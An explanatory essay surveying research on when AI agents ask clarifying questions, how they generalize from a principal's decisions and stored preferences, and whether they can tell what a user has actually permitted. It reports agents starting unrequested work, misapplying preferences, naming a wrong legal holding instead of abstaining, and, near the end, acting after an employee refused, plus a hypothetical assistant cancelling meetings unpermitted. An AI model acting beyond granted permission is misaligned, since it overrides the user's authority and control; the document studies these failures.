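Early in 2026, the leading models were poor at noticing that they needed to ask. *HiL-Bench (Human-in-Loop Benchmark)* (Trinh, Elfeki and colleagues, 2026) tested agents on 300 programming and database tasks, each with three to five essential pieces of information missing, ambiguous or contradictory. Agents could question a simulated person, who answered only if the question addressed one of these problems. The table shows how often each model solved a database task in at least one of three attempts, and how well it asked questions.

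| Model | Solved with full information | Solved when it had to ask | Gaps it asked about | Questions that addressed a gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.3-Codex | 86.0% | 5.3% | 14.0% | 55.3% |
| GPT-5.4 | 86.0% | 17.3% | 22.7% | 54.3% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 88.7% | 35.3% | 59.2% | 35.6% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 90.7% | 39.3% | 61.2% | 54.3% |

On programming tasks, no model solved more than 10% when it had to ask. The test is deliberately harsh, because an agent fails if it misses a single gap. An agent with a 61% chance of finding each gap would find all four in a task about 14% of the time. In ordinary work, by contrast, a lucky guess or a partly correct result often has some value. Models can also learn to ask better. A smaller model trained with rewards for well-aimed questions improved at both asking and solving tasks, including in the domain it had not trained on.

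An agent that asks often may be asking even when it doesn't need to. *AM-Bench* (2026) controls for this by giving the same system complete and incomplete versions of each task and recording its questions in both. Zhang and colleagues found that how often a model asked didn't predict how much its questions helped. In their October 2026 results, GPT-6-Astra and Grok-4.6 gained more than twice as much per unit of user attention as any other model they tested.

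The value of a question also depends on when the agent asks it. *Ask Early, Ask Late, Ask Right* (Gulati, Gupta and colleagues, 2026) adapted 84 tasks from *LHAW* (2026), a benchmark that removes information from complete tasks and measures how much each question improves the result. The researchers supplied the missing information at fixed points in the work, so the results didn't depend on whether an agent thought to ask. The table gives the success rate on one set of short tasks, again counting the best of three attempts.

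| When the agent got the information | Missing goal | Missing input, such as which data to use |
|---|---|---|
| At the start | 80% | 57% |
| After 10% of the work | 78% | 46% |
| After 30% | 50% | 36% |
| After 50% | 44% | 36% |
| After 90% | 39% | 25% |
| Never | 40% | 33% |

Some of these figures come from only a few tasks, so the overall pattern is more reliable than the exact percentages. An agent that misunderstands the goal builds all its later work on the mistake. For example, it might spend 30 steps on a report for calendar quarters and then learn that the user meant fiscal quarters. By contrast, an agent can sometimes find a missing input by exploring. Agents that received information about inputs very late did worse than agents that never received it.

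The researchers also let three models from late 2025 ask questions freely in 100 sessions each. GPT-5.2 asked at least one question in 52% of its sessions, Claude Sonnet 4.5 in 23%, and Gemini 3 Flash in none. On average, GPT-5.2's first question came 43% of the way through the work and Claude Sonnet 4.5's came 50% of the way through, which is late for a question about the goal. The defendants in *Lehman Brothers* waited even longer, until most of the work was done.

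An agent can't ask everything at the start, because it discovers some gaps only by working. When Trinh and colleagues had Claude Opus 4.6 ask its questions without first looking at the database, the share of gaps it found fell from 61% to 11%. If Dana wants a report on vendor spending, her assistant should ask what the report is for before it begins. If it later finds that an invoice is missing, it can ask about that then.

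### Agents told to proceed without asking

Developers can make agents ask less by instructing them to. In *Proceed Without Asking*, Milco complains that Claude Code kept starting work nobody had requested and reading too much into prompts. Milco traced this to an instruction in the program's files. The instruction tells the agent that the user isn't watching and can't answer questions during a task, although Milco was watching and could answer. It continues, "For reversible actions that follow from the original request, proceed without asking."

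This is one user's account and doesn't prove that the instruction caused the behavior. Milco also found that the program adds the instruction only in some configurations. But the complaint shows a real weakness in relying on reversibility, because a user can undo an unwanted change to a program and still lose half an hour finding and checking it. If the agent has a 20% chance of misreading the request and a mistake would take 30 minutes to fix, the expected loss is 6 minutes, the same as for the permanent deletion. If the user is at the keyboard, a one-minute question is clearly worthwhile.

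The instruction makes more sense for an agent that works overnight, when a question could stop the work until morning. How much a question disrupts the work therefore depends on whether the user is available, and an agent shouldn't assume either way.

Milco added a rule that the agent must ask the user about every technical decision with more than one defensible answer. This overcorrects, since even choosing a font has more than one defensible answer. A better instruction would be to ask before starting anything that would take the user more than ten minutes to check or undo, and to decide smaller matters alone.

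## How well do AI systems generalize from decisions?

An agent that decides small matters alone has to decide most of them as its principal would, and researchers have tested this in several ways. The simplest way to test Dana's assistant would be to hide her answers to last year's invitations, have the assistant predict them, and count the matches. This measures only how often the assistant matches her past answers. A researcher could test whether it generalizes too little by giving it new cases that her decisions plainly cover, such as another vendor's Friday meeting. Adding cases that look similar but fall outside her decisions, such as a Friday lunch, would show whether it generalizes too much.

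A good test includes cases where Dana's preference applies and cases where it doesn't. With only the first kind, an assistant could pass by declining everything, and with only the second, it could pass by ignoring her preference.

### Past cases in place of rules

The case-based approach that Caputo compares with Sunstein's theory began as a proposal. In *Case Repositories*, Feng, Chen and colleagues (2023) collected 33 questions that people might ask an AI system about the law and discussed them with 20 lawyers and law students. The paper explains how to turn such questions into a collection of judged cases, but doesn't test whether consulting the collection helps a model handle new questions.

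*Case Law Grounding* (Chen and Zhang, 2023) tested deciding from precedents on two tasks. One was to decide whether moderators should keep or remove comments in three Reddit communities. The other was to rate how toxic social media posts are, as judged by people who had been personally targeted by toxic posts and by people who had not. Software retrieved the 15 past items most similar to each new one. A person or GPT-4 Turbo marked which of these were relevant precedents, and the most common outcome among the marked cases became the decision. For comparison, other people and the same model decided from written guidelines.

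In four of the five groups, past cases produced significantly more accurate decisions than guidelines did. The gain was 16 to 23 percentage points for people and 21 to 33 for the model. The exception was r/AmItheAsshole, where people ask strangers to judge their disputes.

The researchers also asked the human participants to decide freely after reviewing the past cases. In the four groups where precedents helped, these free decisions were not significantly better than decisions based on guidelines, so the gain depended on making the chosen cases binding. In r/AmItheAsshole, however, only the free decisions beat those based on guidelines.

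"Accurate" here means matching what the moderators had done or the group's average rating of the post, so the experiment measures only agreement with past labels. The comparison also favors cases over written guidelines, because 15 past outcomes reveal unwritten community habits that the guidelines leave out. A system can copy a habit without knowing the reason for it. Some of the human results are based on very little data, since participants from r/Coronavirus judged a single batch of ten comments.

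These results are now mostly out of date, because GPT-4 Turbo assessed each past case separately. The researchers couldn't fit all the cases into one prompt, but a current model can read far more at once and compare them with one another. Caputo has since joined the group to improve the method. Much of the other recent work addresses the harder question of whether a system can recognize when something it has learned about a person doesn't apply.

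### Corrections that spread too far

Stephan, Khazatsky and colleagues (2024) studied this problem in *RLVF*, using feedback such as "Don't use emojis when drafting emails to my boss." They assembled 100 pieces of feedback, each meant to apply only in some situations, and tried six ways of teaching them to Mistral-7B, a small model. They tested for both too little generalization and too much by measuring how much better the model followed the feedback where it applied and how much its behavior changed where it didn't.

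The harder questions were near misses. If the feedback was to answer Python coding questions with code alone, a near miss might be a question about which C++ libraries are good for trees.

| Method | Follows feedback where it applies (higher is better) | Changes behavior elsewhere (lower is better) |
|---|---|---|
| Feedback in the prompt, with an instruction to apply it only where relevant | 0.68 | 0.50 |
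| The same, but the model first reasons about whether it applies | 0.40 | 0.25 |
| Training on answers revised to follow the feedback | 0.47 | 0.27 |
| The same, plus unchanged answers to other questions | 0.37 | 0.13 |
| Training to prefer revised answers over the originals | 0.33 | 0.52 |
| C3PO, the researchers' method | 0.56 | 0.15 |

The paper's overall score is the average of the first column and one minus the second. A model that ignored all feedback would score zero in both columns and 0.5 overall. Putting the feedback in the prompt scored 0.59, only slightly better, and C3PO scored 0.71.

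C3PO trains the model to minimize

L = L_pref(in scope) + λ₁ · L_copy(unrelated) + λ₂ · L_copy(near misses)

The first term rewards the model for preferring an answer revised to follow the feedback over its original answer. The other two terms reward it for reproducing its original answers to unrelated questions and to near misses, and λ₁ and λ₂ are the weights on these two terms.

This method requires someone to decide which questions are in scope. In the experiment, another model, GPT-4, wrote the in-scope questions and the near misses, and graded the answers for most of the feedback. That works well enough for feedback about emojis and bosses. But for Dana's remark about vendor calls, GPT-4 would have had to guess whether a Tuesday call was in scope, which is the question her assistant needs to answer.

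### Stored preferences in the wrong place

Assistants with memory have the same difficulty on a larger scale, because they carry many facts about a user into every conversation. *OP-Bench* (Hu, Long and colleagues, 2026) compares models with and without memory systems on 1,700 test questions about 20 users. Without memory, GPT-4o-mini scored 99.9 out of 100 for leaving out personal details on questions unrelated to anything the user cared about. With four memory systems, it scored between 38 and 78. Across all the models and systems, memory lowered the overall score by 26 to 61%.

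This part of the test measures only whether an assistant generalizes too much. An assistant without memory has no memories to misuse, so its near-perfect score doesn't show that it generalizes well. The overall score is also an imperfect measure of generalization, since about half of the questions test whether answers are repetitive.

Hu and colleagues offer a plausible explanation. The memory systems returned stored facts even when none was relevant, and the models gave these facts more than twice as much weight as the user's question, after adjusting for length. Worse recall didn't necessarily help. One system scored only 6 out of 100 on a separate recall test but still cut GPT-4o-mini's overall score by 44%.

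The models in that study are now old, but *PairPref* found a similar problem in much newer ones, including GPT-6 Astra and Claude Opus 5. The benchmark has 1,227 pairs of situations, and the stored preference should guide the answer in only one situation of each pair. Let U⁺ be how often a model uses the preference where it fits, and U⁻ how often it does so where it doesn't. The benchmark scores selectivity as

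Δ = U⁺ − U⁻

A model scores zero if it always uses the preference or never uses it. When the models chose among four prepared replies, seven of the eight scored between 51 and 65 out of 100. They chose correctly in both situations in 24 to 66% of pairs.

The models did much worse when they wrote their own answers. Both answers suited their situations in only 4 to 18% of pairs. In 71 to 92% of pairs, the models applied the preference in both situations, so the main error was overgeneralizing. This error was just as common in pairs where the same model had picked the right replies from the list, so a model may recognize that a preference doesn't apply and still act on it. This is a bad sign for agents, which usually have to devise their own actions.

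Simple remedies had limited effects. Cutting the list of memories from 16 to 5 brought no consistent improvement. Telling the models that a preference can be true without applying reduced Claude Opus 5's misuse from 11.5% to 3.6% when it chose among replies, but such instructions had less effect when models wrote their own replies.

Some of the apparent errors are debatable. In one example, a user who drinks only hand-poured, single-origin coffee is at a market with just enough credit for the self-serve urn. Claude Opus 5 advised skipping the urn and getting coffee later at another shop. The benchmark counts this as a failure because the user's limited credit should have outweighed the preference, but someone who drinks only hand-poured coffee might well agree with the advice. The researchers also excluded answers that covered both possibilities, such as one recommendation if the user is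 alone and another if they have company, although a careful assistant might sometimes answer that way. Two human annotators almost always agreed about when a preference applied, but they judged a revised sample of the pairs, separate from the collection used to test the models.

*How Does Personalized Memory Shape LLM Behavior?* (2026) asks models whether a preference should be ignored, should support the answer or should dominate it. The coffee drinker's preference might reasonably support an answer. For instance, the assistant could mention the better shop while pointing out that the urn is affordable. *BenchPreS* (2026) tests whether models apply and suppress preferences according to a message's recipient and purpose. On average, 1.7 stored preferences per setting belong in the message and 3.3 don't, so a model that used them all would be wrong about most of them.

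Most of these tests use invented users, whose preferences are probably neater than those of real users. *PersonaMem-v3* (2026) instead uses anonymized records of what people did on real platforms, and tests agents' actions as well as their conversation. But these records show only what people did, so someone still has to judge when a preference should have applied.

### Predicting what a user will permit

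*Towards Automating Data Access Permissions in AI Agents* (2025) tries to predict whether users will let an agent see their data. Its predictor uses each user's earlier decisions, including which tool requested which data. The researchers used this history because they had found that each person's decisions were fairly consistent within one area of life and carried over to others. They had also found groups of users who made similar decisions, so they tried adding collaborative filtering, which predicts a person's choices from those of similar people.

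Scoring this kind of prediction by agreement with recorded choices can be misleading when people nearly always say yes. Claude Code's users approve 97% of its permission prompts, so a program that always predicted "approve" would agree with them 97% of the time but miss every refusal. Suppose another program, tested on 1,000 requests, catches 24 of the 30 refusals but wrongly predicts refusal for 40 requests that users would approve. Its 46 errors lower its agreement to 95.4%, but most people would rather use it to protect their files.

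Researchers should report two kinds of error separately. A system generalizes too much from past approvals when it predicts approval but the user would refuse, and too little when it predicts refusal but the user would approve.

Collaborative filtering also raises a problem of authority. If a thousand people like Dana share their calendars with a travel tool, that is some evidence that she would too. Their choices are like rulings from another state's courts, which a judge may find persuasive but doesn't have to follow. An assistant can use those choices to decide what to suggest to Dana, but only she can permit access to her calendar.

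### Finding the right holding

Tests on legal material come closer to the comparison with courts, and lawyers have already done much of the labeling. When an American court cites a case, it often states in parentheses what the case held. CaseHOLD, a widely used test, hides this statement and asks a model to pick it from five candidates, four of which are similarly worded statements from other cases. The test again measures agreement with past labels, since the right answer is whatever the citing court wrote.

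*Commit or Abstain?* (Demir, 2026) changed the test so that it could also detect overreach. Demir replaced the correct holding with a similar one from another case in 1,670 of the 5,314 questions, and gave every question an option to answer that none of the holdings was right. The paper compared ordinary language models with "decision models", which return a probability for each option instead of writing text. The last two rows of the table show decision models.

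| Model | Right answer on the standard test | Picked a holding when none was right | Said "none" when one was right |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini | 67.4% | 85.6% | 2.1% |
| Claude Haiku 5.5 | 75.2% | 81.1% | 2.6% |
| GPT-6 Luna | 77.6% | 67.1% | 2.8% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 88.2% | 37.8% | 4.2% |
| pplx-decider | 88.1% | 56.5% | 1.8% |
| Jev | 78.3% | 30.1% | 26.2% |

Gemini 3.8 Flash and pplx-decider, the two most accurate models, got almost the same score on the standard test, but when no holding was right, pplx-decider picked one much more often than Gemini did. If an assistant with the same weakness were asked which of Dana's decisions covers a new invitation, and none did, it would name the closest one instead of saying that she hasn't decided.

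Jev was the most cautious model when no holding was right, but it also rejected about a quarter of the correct holdings. In Dana's case, that would mean many unnecessary questions.

When Demir accepted Gemini's answer only if a second model, pplx-decider, agreed, wrong citations fell from 18.4% to 9.4% of questions. Unnecessary reviews, in which a person had to check a question that did have a correct answer, rose from 3.0% to 12.7%. Requiring agreement is worthwhile if a wrong citation does more than about 1.1 times (9.7 ÷ 9.0) as much harm as an unnecessary review, which is nearly always true in court.

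The test is weak evidence of what the best models can do, because Demir chose mostly small, cheap models and ran the language models at their lowest reasoning settings. Picking a holding from a list is also easier than finding one in a long opinion. The strongest models could pick the right holding about three times in four from the case's citation alone, so they had already learned much of the law. But their accuracy didn't depend on this, since removing names and citations lowered it by no more than 5.7 points.

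None of these experiments tests whether a model can separate a holding from a dictum, as Dana's assistant must do with her remark about vendor calls. *Challenges for Generative AI in Legal Reasoning* (Linna and Linna, 2025) lists this among the hardest tasks for AI in judging, but it argues the point without testing any models.

Other researchers test whether models can tell if a precedent is still good law. *Do LLMs Truly Understand When a Precedent Is Overruled?* (2025) gives a model the text of a decision and asks which earlier case it overruled. *Validate Your Authority* (2026) has models label how later courts treated a case, for example by overruling, criticizing or distinguishing it. Both tasks rely on a later opinion that discusses the earlier case. Dana's assistant rarely has such a clear record, because she may start accepting Friday meetings without commenting on her earlier decisions.

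### Spotting a difference that matters

In *Thinking Longer, Not Always Smarter*, Zhang, Grabmair and colleagues (2025) tested the skill an agent needs to distinguish a case. They gave models pairs of invented trade secret cases, each with four factors from CATO's list. A difference counted if it made the precedent's winning side weaker in the new case, as in the a fortiori model. It was significant if one side could emphasize it and the other couldn't play it down by pointing to another fact that served the same purpose. For example, Dana might turn down a vendor because she finds vendors tedious. If the next visitor is a recruiter she finds just as tedious, the change from vendor to recruiter isn't significant.

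| Task | Accuracy of the five reasoning models |
|---|---|
| List every difference | 100% |
| Say whether a given difference can be emphasized and whether it can be played down | 65–92% |
| List every significant difference | 11–34% |

The paper's results don't support its broad conclusion that language models have "fundamental limitations" in this kind of reasoning. They are also a poor guide to current models, because the newest model tested was GPT-5, from August 2025. The paper's comparison of two Qwen3 versions suggests that the skill can improve quickly with training. The version that didn't reason before answering got 30% on the second task and 0% on the third, while the version trained to reason got 79% and 34%.

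The scoring was also strict, because one missing or extra difference made the whole answer wrong. GPT-5 was right about a single difference 92% of the time. If it had judged four differences independently at that rate, it would have got all four right about 72% of the time. But it scored below 34% on the third task, so strict scoring explains only part of the drop.

The strict score also treats two opposite errors the same way. A model that misses a significant difference between cases will apply a precedent too broadly, while one that invents a difference will apply it too narrowly.

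The paper's title refers to the finding that models produced more reasoning on questions they got wrong. On the second task, GPT-5 produced 45% more reasoning when it was wrong than when it was right. This doesn't show that thinking less would have helped, because harder questions probably cause both longer reasoning and more mistakes.

The researchers calculated the correct answers with a short program that applies fixed rules to a diagram of how the factors relate. An agent that can write and run code could do the same without errors. Dana's calendar has no such diagram, so her assistant would first have to work out which facts serve the same purpose for her. The test gives the models that information, so it doesn't measure whether they could find it themselves. *PairPref* comes closer to this harder task because it describes situations in ordinary language, and models released in 2026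 still often fail it.

### The right answer for the wrong reason

An agent can agree with nearly all of its principal's later choices without knowing the reason for them. Suppose Dana receives 100 invitations, and one assistant correctly believes that she avoids Fridays, while another believes that she avoids vendors.

| Invitations | Number | Dana | "No Fridays" | "No vendors" |
|---|---|---|---|---|
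| Colleagues, Monday to Thursday | 60 | Accepts | Accepts | Accepts |
| Vendors, Friday | 34 | Declines | Declines | Declines |
| Vendors, Tuesday | 3 | Accepts | Accepts | Declines |
| Colleagues, Friday | 3 | Declines | Declines | Accepts |

The second assistant agrees with Dana 94% of the time, and testing it on 1,000 invitations of the same kinds would produce the same percentage. Its mistake shows only in the two bottom rows. A researcher who wants to know whether an agent has found the reason should therefore write more cases like those, changing one fact at a time. An assistant that passes may still be relying on a fact the researcher didn't change.

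A model can also match people's choices closely and still choose badly, if those choices were bad. In Anthropic's experiment, testers let through 86.4% of the dangerous commands, so a model that predicted their clicks perfectly would have let through the same ones.

A correct prediction does not give an agent authority to act. Suppose Dana's assistant predicts that she will approve 50 expenses, asks her about each one, and is right every time. The assistant has shown that it can predict her answers, but it had permission for each payment only because she approved it. She may also have approved some of them only because being asked let her check the amount.

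A test of authority therefore has to compare the agent's act with what the principal had allowed by then. Anthropic's 52 cases of overreach come close, because an employee had refused each action or someone had flagged it. A fuller test would label each case for both what the principal wanted and what she had permitted, and would let the agent act, refrain or ask. If Dana's assistant canceled her colleague's budget reviews so that she could write, the cancellation might match what Dana wanted, but she had not permitted it.
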